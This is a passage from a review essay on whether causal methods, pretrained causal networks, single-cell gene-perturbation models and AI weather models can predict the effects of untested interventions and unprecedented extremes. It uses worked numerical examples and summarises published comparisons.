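Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that these results are compatible with the theory. According to the theory, a predictor built on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if the data include every direct cause and the new domain differs only through interventions on the features. Such a predictor can still do worse than others under mild changes. In the paper's simulations, causal features performed best only after a strong shift.

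*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether the features they labelled causal had a stable relationship with the outcome. Several did not. On this view, their study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets, but not how well causal prediction works when those assumptions hold. That seems right, but it is little help to someone with a real dataset, who would also have labelled features as causes and hoped that their relationship with the outcome was stable.

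### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

Zuo and Wang explain how the assumptions can fail even when the labels are correct. Suppose that an outcome Y has some recorded causes C and a hidden cause U. Then in environment e:

P_e(Y | C) = Σ_u P(Y | C, u) · P_e(u | C)

The first factor is the mechanism, which is the same everywhere. The second is how common each value of the hidden cause is among people with the same recorded causes, and that can vary from place to place. So the recorded causes need not be invariant, even though all of them are real causes. A feature that is not a cause may carry information about the hidden cause.

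Their running example has two equations:

- Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

One can read Y as the severity of an illness, C₁ as a hidden infection, C₂ as a recorded cause such as frailty, and X as a blood test that responds to both. C₁, C₂ and the noise terms are independent and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For models fitted to undisturbed data, the average squared errors follow from the equations:

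| | Using C₂ only | Using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Everyone's infection is worse by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| The blood test reads 4 too high | 2 | 5.5 |
| The blood test becomes noisy (standard deviation 4) | 2 | 5.5 |

Although the blood test causes nothing, leaving it out would be a serious mistake during an epidemic, and keeping it would be a mistake if the laboratory's machine broke. Neither choice is safer in general, which is consistent with the results of Nastl and Hardt if such stand-ins remained reliable in most of the domains they tested.

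Zuo and Wang propose an algorithm that decides whether to use features like X in each new environment by looking only at the features there, not at outcomes. In this example, a noisy machine is easy to detect because it raises the variance of X from 3 to 19. But a machine that reads 4 too high and an infection that is worse by 4 both raise X by 4 and leave C₂ unchanged. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the features is enough in such cases. The algorithm also needs training environments in which the stand-in sometimes failed, so it can learn nothing from a blood test that has always worked. In simulations and two applications, the algorithm predicted better than any fixed choice of features, though the gain was small for census incomes.

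Causal structure should matter most under strong disruptions, and some experiments support this. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) found that, on gene data, using invariant features led to less severe errors than pooling all the data when someone had intervened on a misleading predictor. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) found that, in an invented lung-cancer example, a causally constrained model did worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data.

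Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, built a more extreme case. They trained a network to recognise a property A in artificial data that also had a second property, B, which was easier to recognise. They set B at random in 400 of the 40,000 training examples and made it equal to A in the rest. The network recognised A with 99.97% accuracy when B matched it, but only 58.56% when B was random, because it had mostly learned to recognise B. Giving the 400 examples as much total weight as all the others combined raised accuracy to 68.65% when B was random, but lowered it to 93.24% when B matched A.

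Sreekumar and Boddeti's remedy uses the causal diagram. Setting B at random makes it independent of A, so they penalise the network if its internal representations of A and B remain related in those 400 examples. This made the network more robust in tests on artificial data, faces and online comments. The method needs at least a few cases in which somebody tried the intervention, and there are none for many serious threats.

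### Predicting a stronger action than any tried

*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) considers actions that people have tried only in mild forms. Suppose doctors have given a drug in doses from 0 to 1 and want to know what a dose of 2 would do. The paper proves that fitting a curve of outcomes against doses and extending it cannot work in general, because two causal systems can have the same curve over the doses tried and different curves beyond them.

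Their method assumes more structure between the action and the outcome:

- Z = M · A + V
- X = g(Z)
- Y = ℓ(Z) + U

In the example, A is the dose and Z is a hormone level that the drug raises. V is the patient's natural deviation from the average level, X is a set of blood measurements that reflect Z, and Y is a health outcome. U stands for the other influences on Y and may be related to V. The functions g and ℓ can be nonlinear, but the effect of A on Z must be linear to allow prediction beyond the doses tried.

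A second assumption is that V can take any value, so some patients on ordinary doses already have hormone levels that others would reach only on a higher dose. Suppose M is 2, V has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and hormone levels above 5 are dangerous. On a dose of 1, the highest tried, about one patient in 740 goes above 5. On a dose of 2, about 16% would. Doctors can use the straight line to predict hormone levels on the new dose, and learn the effects of those levels from the rare patients who already have them.

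Those patients may be unusual in other ways, which would make V a confounder. If doctors could measure the hormone directly, the procedure would have three steps:

1. Fit a straight line of hormone level against dose. The slope is M, and each patient's distance from the line is V.
2. Fit the outcome as the sum of a function of Z and a function of V. The second function absorbs whatever patients with naturally high levels have in common, so the first reflects the hormone's own effect.
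3. For a new dose a*, calculate M · a* + V for every patient in the data, apply the function of Z to each result and take the average.

The output is what the average outcome would be if everyone received dose a*. The second step works only if the combinations of dose and V in the data meet certain conditions, because otherwise it could not distinguish the two functions.

When nobody can measure Z, a neural network has to reconstruct it from X. Saengkyongam and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. They penalize any departure from a straight-line relationship between the dose and the average of the compressed numbers. Under their assumptions, this recovers Z up to a change of scale and origin (or a similar linear mixing, if Z has several components), which is enough for the three steps. They assume, among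 other things, that different values of Z never produce the same X and that the measurements add no noise.

Every experiment in the paper used simulated data. In one, the true outcome curve was wavy, and a standard neural network failed just outside the range of actions in the training data. The new method improved as that range widened, and it was nearly perfect when the range ran from −1.2 to 1.2. In harder tests with up to ten hidden variables, the training actions were between −1 and 1 and the test actions between −3 and −1. The method's errors were much lower than the standard network's and about as low as those of a version given the true hidden variables.

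This method has two limitations when applied to a real threat. First, relevant evidence quickly becomes scarce at lower doses. In the example, half the patients on a dose of 3 would have hormone levels above 6, but only about three in 100,000 do on a dose of 1, so a study of 10,000 people would probably include none. Second, the drug's effect on the hormone may stop being linear just beyond the tested doses, as with the material that bends steadily and then snaps, and the records from lower doses would look the same either way.

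The method also can't predict a harm that is absent from the data. It learns that levels above 5 are dangerous from the few patients who reached them. It can show that a harm affecting one patient in 740 would become common under a stronger action. For a harm that has never happened, Y would have to be a graded warning sign instead, such as an irregular heartbeat.

### Networks trained on invented causal models

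All the methods so far need an analyst to set up each problem. A causal foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, on synthetic data. Users can then apply it to any table of records without further training. According to *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), this replaces studying the dataset, proposing a causal mechanism, choosing an estimator that fits the mechanism and training that estimator for each new problem.

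Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, introduced one of the first such networks. Its training repeats four steps across millions of invented systems:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random, with its own diagram, equations and noise.
2. Run the model to produce a table of ordinary records, in which its own equations decide who gets the treatment.
3. For some further cases, set the treatment from outside and calculate the outcomes.
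4. Give the network the table, the features of one further case and its treatment, and adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the calculated outcome.

In symbols, the fourth step reduces −log q(y | do(t), x, D), where D is the table, x the features, t the treatment, y the outcome and q the network's predicted probability. Real data could rarely be used this way, because nobody knows what would have happened under the treatment a person did not get. With invented systems, the developers can always calculate that outcome. After training, a user supplies a real table and a yes-or-no treatment, and the network outputs a probability distribution over what would happen if someone imposed that treatment. Do-PFN is small by current standards, with 7.3 million adjustable weights, and took 48 hours to train on a single graphics card.

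Robertson and colleagues tested it mainly on synthetic data from six kinds of causal diagram, with 100 datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions significantly better than standard prediction models did. One of those models was a network trained on the same invented systems to predict ordinary outcomes, so training on interventions helped. It also performed about as well as methods that had been given the true diagram. For two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, its predictions were compared with effects that software had calculated from a widely accepted diagram, not with the results of a real experiment.

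The invented systems are the assumption here. The training minimises the network's average error over the systems that its developers chose to generate, which says nothing definite about a real system unlike them. Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, examined one way of being unlike them. Random neural networks had supplied the equations in training, and the team replaced these with functions built from random waves. They compared Do-PFN with a newer network of their own, TabPFN-CFM, and with four standard methods for estimating treatment effects. These are the average squared errors on 1,024 records per dataset:

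| | Ordinary outcomes | Outcomes after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | 0.782 | 0.966 |
| Four standard methods | 0.565 to 0.577 | 0.885 to 0.909 |
| TabPFN-CFM | 0.537 | 0.765 |
| TabPFN-CFM, given the true diagram | 0.538 | 0.739 |

Do-PFN did well on familiar kinds of system, but on unfamiliar ones it did worse than methods with no causal pretraining. TabPFN-CFM did better than all of them, though these are its developers' own figures. On the law school data, TabPFN-CFM's error after an intervention was 0.904, slightly worse than Do-PFN's 0.900. A new family of functions is also a milder novelty than a mechanism nobody thought to include.

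Many threats develop over time, which tables of separate cases do not capture. In *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, Thumm and Chen (2026) generated 100,000 synthetic systems that change over time, including some whose causal diagram switches partway through. A small network trained on them could predict the effects of interventions in other synthetic systems about as accurately as standard models fitted to each one. They call this demonstration preliminary and have not compared their synthetic systems with real ones.

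### When the data do not settle the effect

A pretrained network produces an answer even when the effect is not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow more than one value. The two coin systems, for example, have identical records, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 always if Y copies X, and only half the time if both copy a hidden coin. If a network's training included both systems equally often, the best it could do is average them and give Y = 1 a probability of 75%. If nine in ten of the training systems were of the first type, the answer would be 95%. More coin tosses would change neither figure, because the difference comes entirely from the developers' choice of training systems.

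Do-PFN's predictions reflect this kind of ignorance to some extent. In the one test where a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine, it predicted a wide range of outcomes, and the true outcomes fell within its ranges about as often as they should. But the test systems were synthetic too. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) notes that causal foundation models have largely produced either single estimates or probabilities that depend on the choice of training systems.

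A safer answer would be the full range of effects that the data allow. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) point out that earlier networks cannot guarantee this range, because their training may leave out some of the systems that fit the data. Bellot and Dhir found a way to include every such system when the variables have a limited number of values. With two yes-or-no variables, where X may affect Y, there are only eight types of case. X is either 0 or 1, and Y responds to X in one of four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite. Every causal system of this kind is a mixture of the eight types. If Y copies X, every case is one of the two "same as X" types. If both copy a hidden coin, half the cases have X = 1 and Y always 1, and the other half have X = 0 and Y always 0.

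Bellot and Dhir train a network on random mixtures chosen so that every possible mixture has some chance of appearing. They prove that, with enough data and a large enough network, the range of its answers converges to the range that the data allow. For the coins, this range is from 1/2 to 1. In tests on two yes-or-no variables, the network's ranges contained the true range in at least 99% of runs. Each range took about 4 to 25 milliseconds to calculate, depending on the size of the dataset, while an older method took more than a second. But with 400 records, the network's ranges covered on average 63% of the scale from 0 to 1, and the older method's were equally wide. People often can't use a range that wide to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works with many variables.

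An analyst can narrow the range of possible effects by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden confounders affect the treatment or the outcome. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network that takes a dataset, a causal question and an assumed strength of hidden confounding, and returns a lower and an upper bound on the effect. A user can then raise the assumed strength until the bounds include serious harm, and consider whether confounding that strong is plausible.

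### What has to stay the same

Each of these methods could have something to offer the invented hospital that sends every asthma patient to intensive care, if its managers were willing to assume that some part of the mechanism stays the same:

- With the transport formula, they could use death rates from a hospital that treats asthma patients on the ward. They would have to assume that the ward is equally dangerous for such patients in both hospitals.
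- With invariance methods, they could pool records from many hospitals, at least one of which has put asthma patients on the ward. They would have to assume that asthma and the type of care affect survival in the same way everywhere, including in their own hospital.
- With intervention extrapolation, they could use differences in how long patients stayed in intensive care, say from three days to seven, to predict the result of no days at all. They would have to assume that each day less changes a patient's underlying condition by the same amount.
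- With a pretrained network, they would need no other data. They would have to assume that their hospital resembles the systems its developers invented, and because the records include no asthma patients on the ward, the answer for those patients would come mostly from that assumption.

The managers can partly check some of these assumptions, for instance by comparing outcomes for patients without asthma on the two hospitals' wards. If the outcomes differ, the transport formula is probably unsafe for asthma patients as well. If they match, one hospital's ward might still be more dangerous for asthma patients, perhaps because its nurses have less experience with asthma attacks. If the ward's ventilation harboured a bacterium never present in any hospital in the data, all four methods would miss the danger, because it isn't part of anything they hold constant.

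## Predicting gene changes that were never tested

Cell biology is one of the few fields where researchers have directly tested, on a large scale, whether learned systems can predict the effects of untried interventions. This is possible because biologists can alter hundreds of genes in cells in a dish, hide some of the results from a model and check its predictions against them, whereas a hospital cannot send asthma patients to an ordinary ward just to find out whose prediction was right.

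### The experiment

A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA. Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn a chosen gene down or up. Some days later they count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell and compare the altered cells with control cells, whose genes they left alone. The counting destroys the cell, as Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, point out, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after. The comparison is between averages. ("Perturbation" is the field's word for an alteration of this kind.)

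Turning a gene up or down is an intervention in Pearl's sense. One widely used dataset, from Norman and colleagues, records the activity of 19,264 genes in the leukaemia cell line K562 after researchers turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. Those 19,264 genes could form more than 185 million pairs, so laboratories will only ever test a small fraction of them.

The model has two tasks. The first is to predict the effect of altering a gene that nobody altered in the training data. The second is to predict the effect of altering two genes together, which is easier if the training data include each gene altered alone and hardest if they include neither.

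### How GEARS and pretrained cell models make a prediction

GEARS, a neural network from Stanford University, relies on existing knowledge about how genes are related. Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Give each gene two lists of numbers, one for how it responds to alterations and one for what altering it does to other genes.
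2. Link the genes in two networks. In the first, neighbours are genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together. In the second, they are genes that a public database assigns to similar biological processes.
3. Blend each gene's numbers with those of its neighbours, so that a gene nobody has altered borrows from genes that somebody has.
4. Add the numbers for the altered genes to those of every other gene, and pass the results through further layers that output the predicted activity levels.

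The main assumption is that genes with similar known roles have similar effects. Roohani and colleagues acknowledge that GEARS predicts poorly for genes with few links, and they had it estimate its own uncertainty. For single alterations, they reported errors 30–50% lower than those of other methods on the 20 genes that changed most. For pairs in which neither gene had been altered before, the improvement was 53%.

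Pretrained cell models such as scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer start from far more data. Their developers first train them on gene activity readings from millions of mostly unaltered cells, typically by hiding some readings and having the model fill them in. They then train the model further on a smaller set of experiments in which genes were altered. They hope the first stage teaches the model which genes depend on which. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes Geneformer's developers as writing that it "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics".

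Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing is a reason to doubt that readings from unaltered cells can predict the effects of untested gene changes, because these readings may not show whether one gene switches on another or a third gene switches on both.

### What adding two effects leaves out

The simplest way to predict a double alteration is to add the two single effects. For each measured gene, the additive baseline is:

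predicted activity = activity with A altered + activity with B altered − activity in control cells

Activity is on a logarithmic scale, on which (in this example) each extra point means twice as much RNA. Suppose a gene has an activity of 5.0 in control cells, 6.0 when A is turned up and 5.5 when B is turned up. The baseline predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5 for the pair. Here are four results that an experiment might give:

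| Measured activity with both altered | Difference from the prediction | Type of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0 | none |
| 5.8 | −0.7 | buffering: a smaller effect than the sum |
| 8.0 | +1.5 | synergistic: a larger effect than the sum |
| 4.5 | −2.0 | opposite: the effect changes direction |

The single experiments are identical in all four rows, so the additive baseline gives 6.5 every time. The interaction is the difference between the measured result and the sum. The baseline always sets this difference to zero, which could hide a serious danger. Roohani and colleagues give the example of two genes that each slow a cell's growth slightly when altered alone but kill the cell when altered together. The blood thinner and the new drug in the transport example were dangerous in the same way.

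### Seven models against simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven models with this crude baseline. Five were pretrained cell models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), three of which needed an added component because they were not designed for this task. The other two were GEARS and CPA, an older neural network.

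For double alterations, they trained the models on all 100 single alterations in the Norman data and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The error measure was the distance between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes:

error = √( Σ (predicted − measured)² )

Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs. The result was the same with other sets of genes and with a correlation-based score.

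The additive baseline can't predict interactions, so the team tested for them separately. In the full dataset they found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction was far enough from the sum of the single effects. No model did better than a "no change" baseline, which predicts that altered cells will be identical to control cells. In effect, that baseline predicts buffering wherever the single effects add up to a large change. The models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were rarely right when they did.

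The team tested predictions for single alterations of unseen genes on three datasets from two earlier studies, and compared the models with two other baselines. For every untested gene, the mean baseline predicts the average result over all the tested genes. The linear baseline adds a correction to that average. To calculate the correction, it describes each gene by ten numbers derived from the training data, and fits a ten-by-ten table of weights that converts the altered gene's numbers into effects on the measured genes. None of the deep models the team could run on these datasets consistently beat either baseline.

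A linear model that described each altered gene by what altering it had done in another cell line was the only approach that consistently beat all the others. Pretraining on millions of mostly unaltered cells gave only a small benefit over using random numbers. This is what one would expect if predicting the effects of interventions mainly requires data on interventions. However, it also means that the linear model was usually predicting the effects of genes that someone had already altered in different cells.

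Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tried to test the models fairly. They asked the original developers to review their code, and when CPA's developers sent a correction that made the results worse, they kept the earlier, better results. They used only four datasets, but these were the ones on which the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had reported success.

Another comparison partly explains why the average does so well. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) correlated predicted changes from control cells with measured changes on three datasets. The average's correlations were a mean of 0.07 higher than those of GEARS and 0.10 higher than those of scGPT. They found that cells with different genes altered mostly look alike, apart from the activity of the altered gene. They also found that some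 altered cells were labelled as controls in a popular version of one dataset.

### Shared differences that inflate the scores

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) investigated this resemblance in ten datasets. In one cell line, 46% of the altered cells were in an early phase of the division cycle, against 25% of the control cells. The team attributes this to chromosome damage, which many of the alterations cause and which stops these cells from dividing. In other datasets, the experimenters had chosen genes with related functions, so altering them had similar effects.

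The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity relative to control cells. Suppose every alteration activates the same 50 stress genes and also affects a few genes specific to that alteration. A model that predicts only the stress response would get a high score for every alteration, even if it had no information about which gene was altered.

To measure the problem, the team calculated how similar in direction each alteration's effect was to the average effect, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.41 across the datasets and 0.76 in one of the most popular. GEARS and scGPT scored higher on datasets with more of this similarity, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91, so a high score mostly reflected the choice of dataset.

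To correct this, they measure changes from the average altered cell instead of from control cells. This subtracts the stress response from both the prediction and the measurement, leaving only what is specific to each alteration. Every method's scores for unseen single genes then fell to low levels. scGPT did slightly better than the rest, including the mean baseline, which had scored best on all ten datasets under the old method of scoring.

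### Replies from the model builders

One response was the model in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on pooled experiments of many types. It takes three labels as input, which identify what the experimenters altered, what they measured and which cells they used. It learns a list of numbers for each label and combines the lists to predict the measurement. Because the experiments don't all have to measure the same things, the model can learn from drug tests and gene alterations together. The team reports that it significantly outperformed GEARS, CPA, scGPT and Geneformer in every setting they studied.

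However, the paper lists the no-change baseline among its comparison methods but not the mean or additive baselines, which had proved harder to beat. The model also trained on results from other cell types, and such data had already made a simple linear model the best in the earlier comparison. It cannot predict the effect of an alteration whose label it has never seen unless someone supplies a suitable description of that alteration.

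*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) argued that the scores were at fault because they made good models look no better than useless ones. *Systema* had instead criticised the scores for making models look too good. A sound score should clearly separate a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative, and Miller and colleagues tested 13 scores for this on 14 datasets. The average squared error and the usual correlation often failed the test. Scores that gave more weight to the relevant genes, or ranked predictions against each other, passed consistently. On those scores, deep models beat the no-change, mean and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one.

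If most genes barely respond, a model trained to minimise average squared error can do well by predicting the average response every time. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes a training method that penalises such predictions. Li and colleagues observed that scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average the longer they trained it.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, partly reconciles these findings. It estimates that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of test cases and do poorly on about 30%. The harder cases are mainly alterations whose effects differ from the average. On these, deep models did better than the baselines at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting how strongly. Most test sets contain more easy cases than hard ones, so overall scores hide this advantage.

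Li and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far in September 2026, covering 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 scores. For unseen single genes, the direct correlation between predicted and measured activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, largely because most genes had barely changed. Finding the genes that did change was much harder. The best model, PerturbNet, listed changed genes with an average overlap of 56% with the true lists, and most other methods failed to find the changed genes reliably in several datasets. For pairs with at least one gene already tested alone, additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models. Pretrained models underestimated synergy between genes.

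Several teams have found scores and cases on which deep models beat simple baselines, so the claim that they never do now looks too strong. Which method wins still depends heavily on the score. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a model that led in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but only 5 of 12 once simple baselines were included. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that a simple linear model beat every deep model it tested on one large dataset. None of these results shows that a model can reliably predict the size of an unusual response.

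### Cells of a kind nobody has altered

A separate task is to predict what a familiar alteration will do in a new type of cell. Scholkemper and Mukherjee (2026), in *Causal Cellular Context Transfer Learning (C3TL)*, state that without further assumptions the effect in the new cells could be anything at all. They assume that:

effect = f(z + ψ)

Here z is a list of numbers for the alteration, ψ is a list for the type of cell, and f is the same function in every case. The new cell type therefore shifts every alteration's numbers by the same amount. They report accurate predictions in new types of cells, but assuming a uniform shift makes it hard to represent a cell type that responds normally to most alterations and disastrously to one.

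Li and colleagues found that no method consistently transferred effects between cell types. Transfer generally worked better between similar cells, but not always. An immune response transferred well between very different cells because the response was much the same in both, while some drug effects transferred poorly between similar cells. As with the transport formula, the mechanism must match in both settings.

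Errors can be large when both the cells and the measuring technique are new. In one such test in *OCCAM*, five deep models had average errors between 0.14 and 0.20, while predicting no change from control cells gave an average error of 0.014. The new model still distinguished between alterations better than the others.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also tested these models in a public contest in 2025. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025). The company Turbine came 15th with a simple regression model first published in 1970, according to its article *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). In the next round, which is harder, teams must predict what turning genes down will do in six cell lines, given only readings from the unaltered cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*,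 2026).

### When the exception is the danger

A low average error is weak evidence that a model would notice a dangerous combination. Take two invented models that predict the activity of 1,000 genes after a double alteration. The first is off by 0.1 on 999 genes and by 3 on the last, a gene whose surge kills the cell. The second predicts the surge exactly but is off by 0.15 on all the others:

- First model: √(999 × 0.1² + 3²) ≈ 4.4
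- Second model: √(999 × 0.15²) ≈ 4.7

The first model scores higher even though it misses the only result that matters. A score that gave extra weight to the most strongly affected genes would reverse the ranking, which is a good reason to use one. But the weights come from past experiments, so even a good weighted score cannot show whether the next untested pair would produce a surge.

Such surges are also rare in the data. In the Norman dataset, only 0.6% of the combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene were synergistic, so a model has few examples to learn from. The most harmful cases may be missing, because cells that die early never reach the sequencing machine. Researchers can still detect a lethal pair by counting how many of its cells remain, but they lose that information if they train and test a model only on readings from the surviving cells.

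Models can sometimes identify a broad type of harm. Viñas Torné and colleagues tested whether predictions for unseen genes could distinguish alterations that destabilise a cell's chromosomes from those that do not. scGPT achieved an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and no other method was substantially better than chance. But the test relied on known examples of chromosome damage caused by altering other genes, so the type of harm was not new.

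An AUC of 0.73 may be enough to help a laboratory decide which genes to test first, since a false alarm wastes one experiment and a missed danger harms only cells in a dish. It would be far too low to justify declaring an untested combination safe for patients.

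## Forecasting storms beyond the training data

A hurricane stronger than any on record differs from past hurricanes in degree. Biologists can test a model by altering an untested pair of genes, but nobody can create a record hurricane to test a forecasting model. Researchers can approximate such a test by deleting the strongest known storms from the training data and checking whether the model predicts them anyway. One model failed that test badly in 2025. Newer models have since done well on record heat, an unprecedented rainstorm in Dubai and several seasons of hurricanes. Whether these successes contradict the failure depends largely on what the training data contained.

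### How a learned weather model makes a forecast

A weather model describes the atmosphere as a long list of numbers, such as the temperature, pressure and wind at every point of a grid that covers the globe. A physics-based model calculates how these numbers change by solving equations for the motion of air. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network:

state six hours from now = network(current state)

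The network learns from pairs of past states six hours apart. To make a forecast, a computer feeds each output back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

Learned weather models now often beat the best physics-based models on standard forecast scores. But the equations of motion used in physics-based models apply to record-breaking storms as well as mild ones, while training constrains a learned model only on the kinds of weather in its data.

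Climate scientists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two kinds:

- A *regional gray swan* exceeds anything in the training data for its own location, but the data include similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong.
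- A *global gray swan* is stronger than any similar event in the training data, anywhere in the world.

"Similar" means the same physical process drives both events. A model could predict a regional gray swan by extrapolating from weaker events nearby or translocating from stronger events elsewhere. For a global gray swan, there are no stronger events to learn from, so the model has to extrapolate.

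### Deleting the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly. ("Tropical cyclone" is the general term for hurricanes and typhoons.) They trained FourCastNet, a model that uses 20 atmospheric variables, on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-point hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

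In one version of the training data, the team removed every snapshot of the atmosphere in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, which might have harmed the model even if the missing storms didn't matter. As a control, they made another version of the same size by removing snapshots at random while keeping all those with strong storms. Two more versions left out strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and the last version kept all the data. They trained five networks on each version from different random starting weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

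The test used the 20 storms between 2018 and 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. For each storm, the team ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which produced 255 forecasts per storm for each version of the training data.

| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
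| A random quarter, none with a strong storm | About the same |
| All with a strong storm anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Those with a strong storm in one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day in September 2023. In nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the complete data or the random control data, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, but about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the model trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened again, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days.

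The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms predicted the first day of intensification with some skill. The predicted storm then almost stopped intensifying near 988 hPa, the limit of the model's tropical training data. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed that limit, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

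A forecaster would have had no warning of this. The model trained without strong storms matched the others on the usual measures of accuracy, globally and in the tropics. It did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and about as well at predicting the paths of Category 5 storms, because the large-scale winds that steer them are not rare. For Hurricane Lee, all the runs agreed on a storm far weaker than the real one, and forecasters often take such agreement as a reason for confidence. The errors were also of the most dangerous kind, because the model predicted a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming.

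The experiment covers only one model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues suspect that the result applies to other models because those models learn in much the same way. The experiment also tests a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, and a model might do better on a storm only slightly stronger than any in its data. Still, because the random control did well, the missing storms almost certainly caused the failure.

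### Storms in another ocean

The model trained without strong tropical storms still had examples of very low pressure, because the team had left in winter storms from outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. These examples did not help, probably because winter storms work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A winter storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and can have very low pressure with only moderate winds.

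Networks forecast strong tropical storms in one ocean much better when their training data included strong storms from another. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 test storms in the Western Pacific would intensify, and for three of them they did about as well as networks trained on the complete data. The same approach worked in the North Atlantic. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between oceans surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Overall, the forecasts were less accurate than those from the complete data, perhaps because the networks had fewer strong storms to learn from.

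As with the transport formula, what the network learned in one place applies in another only if the mechanism is the same in both. But the network has no diagram showing which parts differ, so researchers need experiments to find out what it has transferred.

One might hope that a network which can do this has learned the physics of hurricanes. The team checked this with a relationship that holds in real storms above the lowest layer of air, called gradient-wind balance:

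g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the storm's centre. The right side contains the two forces that oppose it, the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation, where V is the wind speed around the centre and f depends on latitude. The balance held in ERA5 at every distance from the centre. In the forecasts it failed within about 200 km of the centre, about equally for the networks trained on everything and those trained without strong storms.

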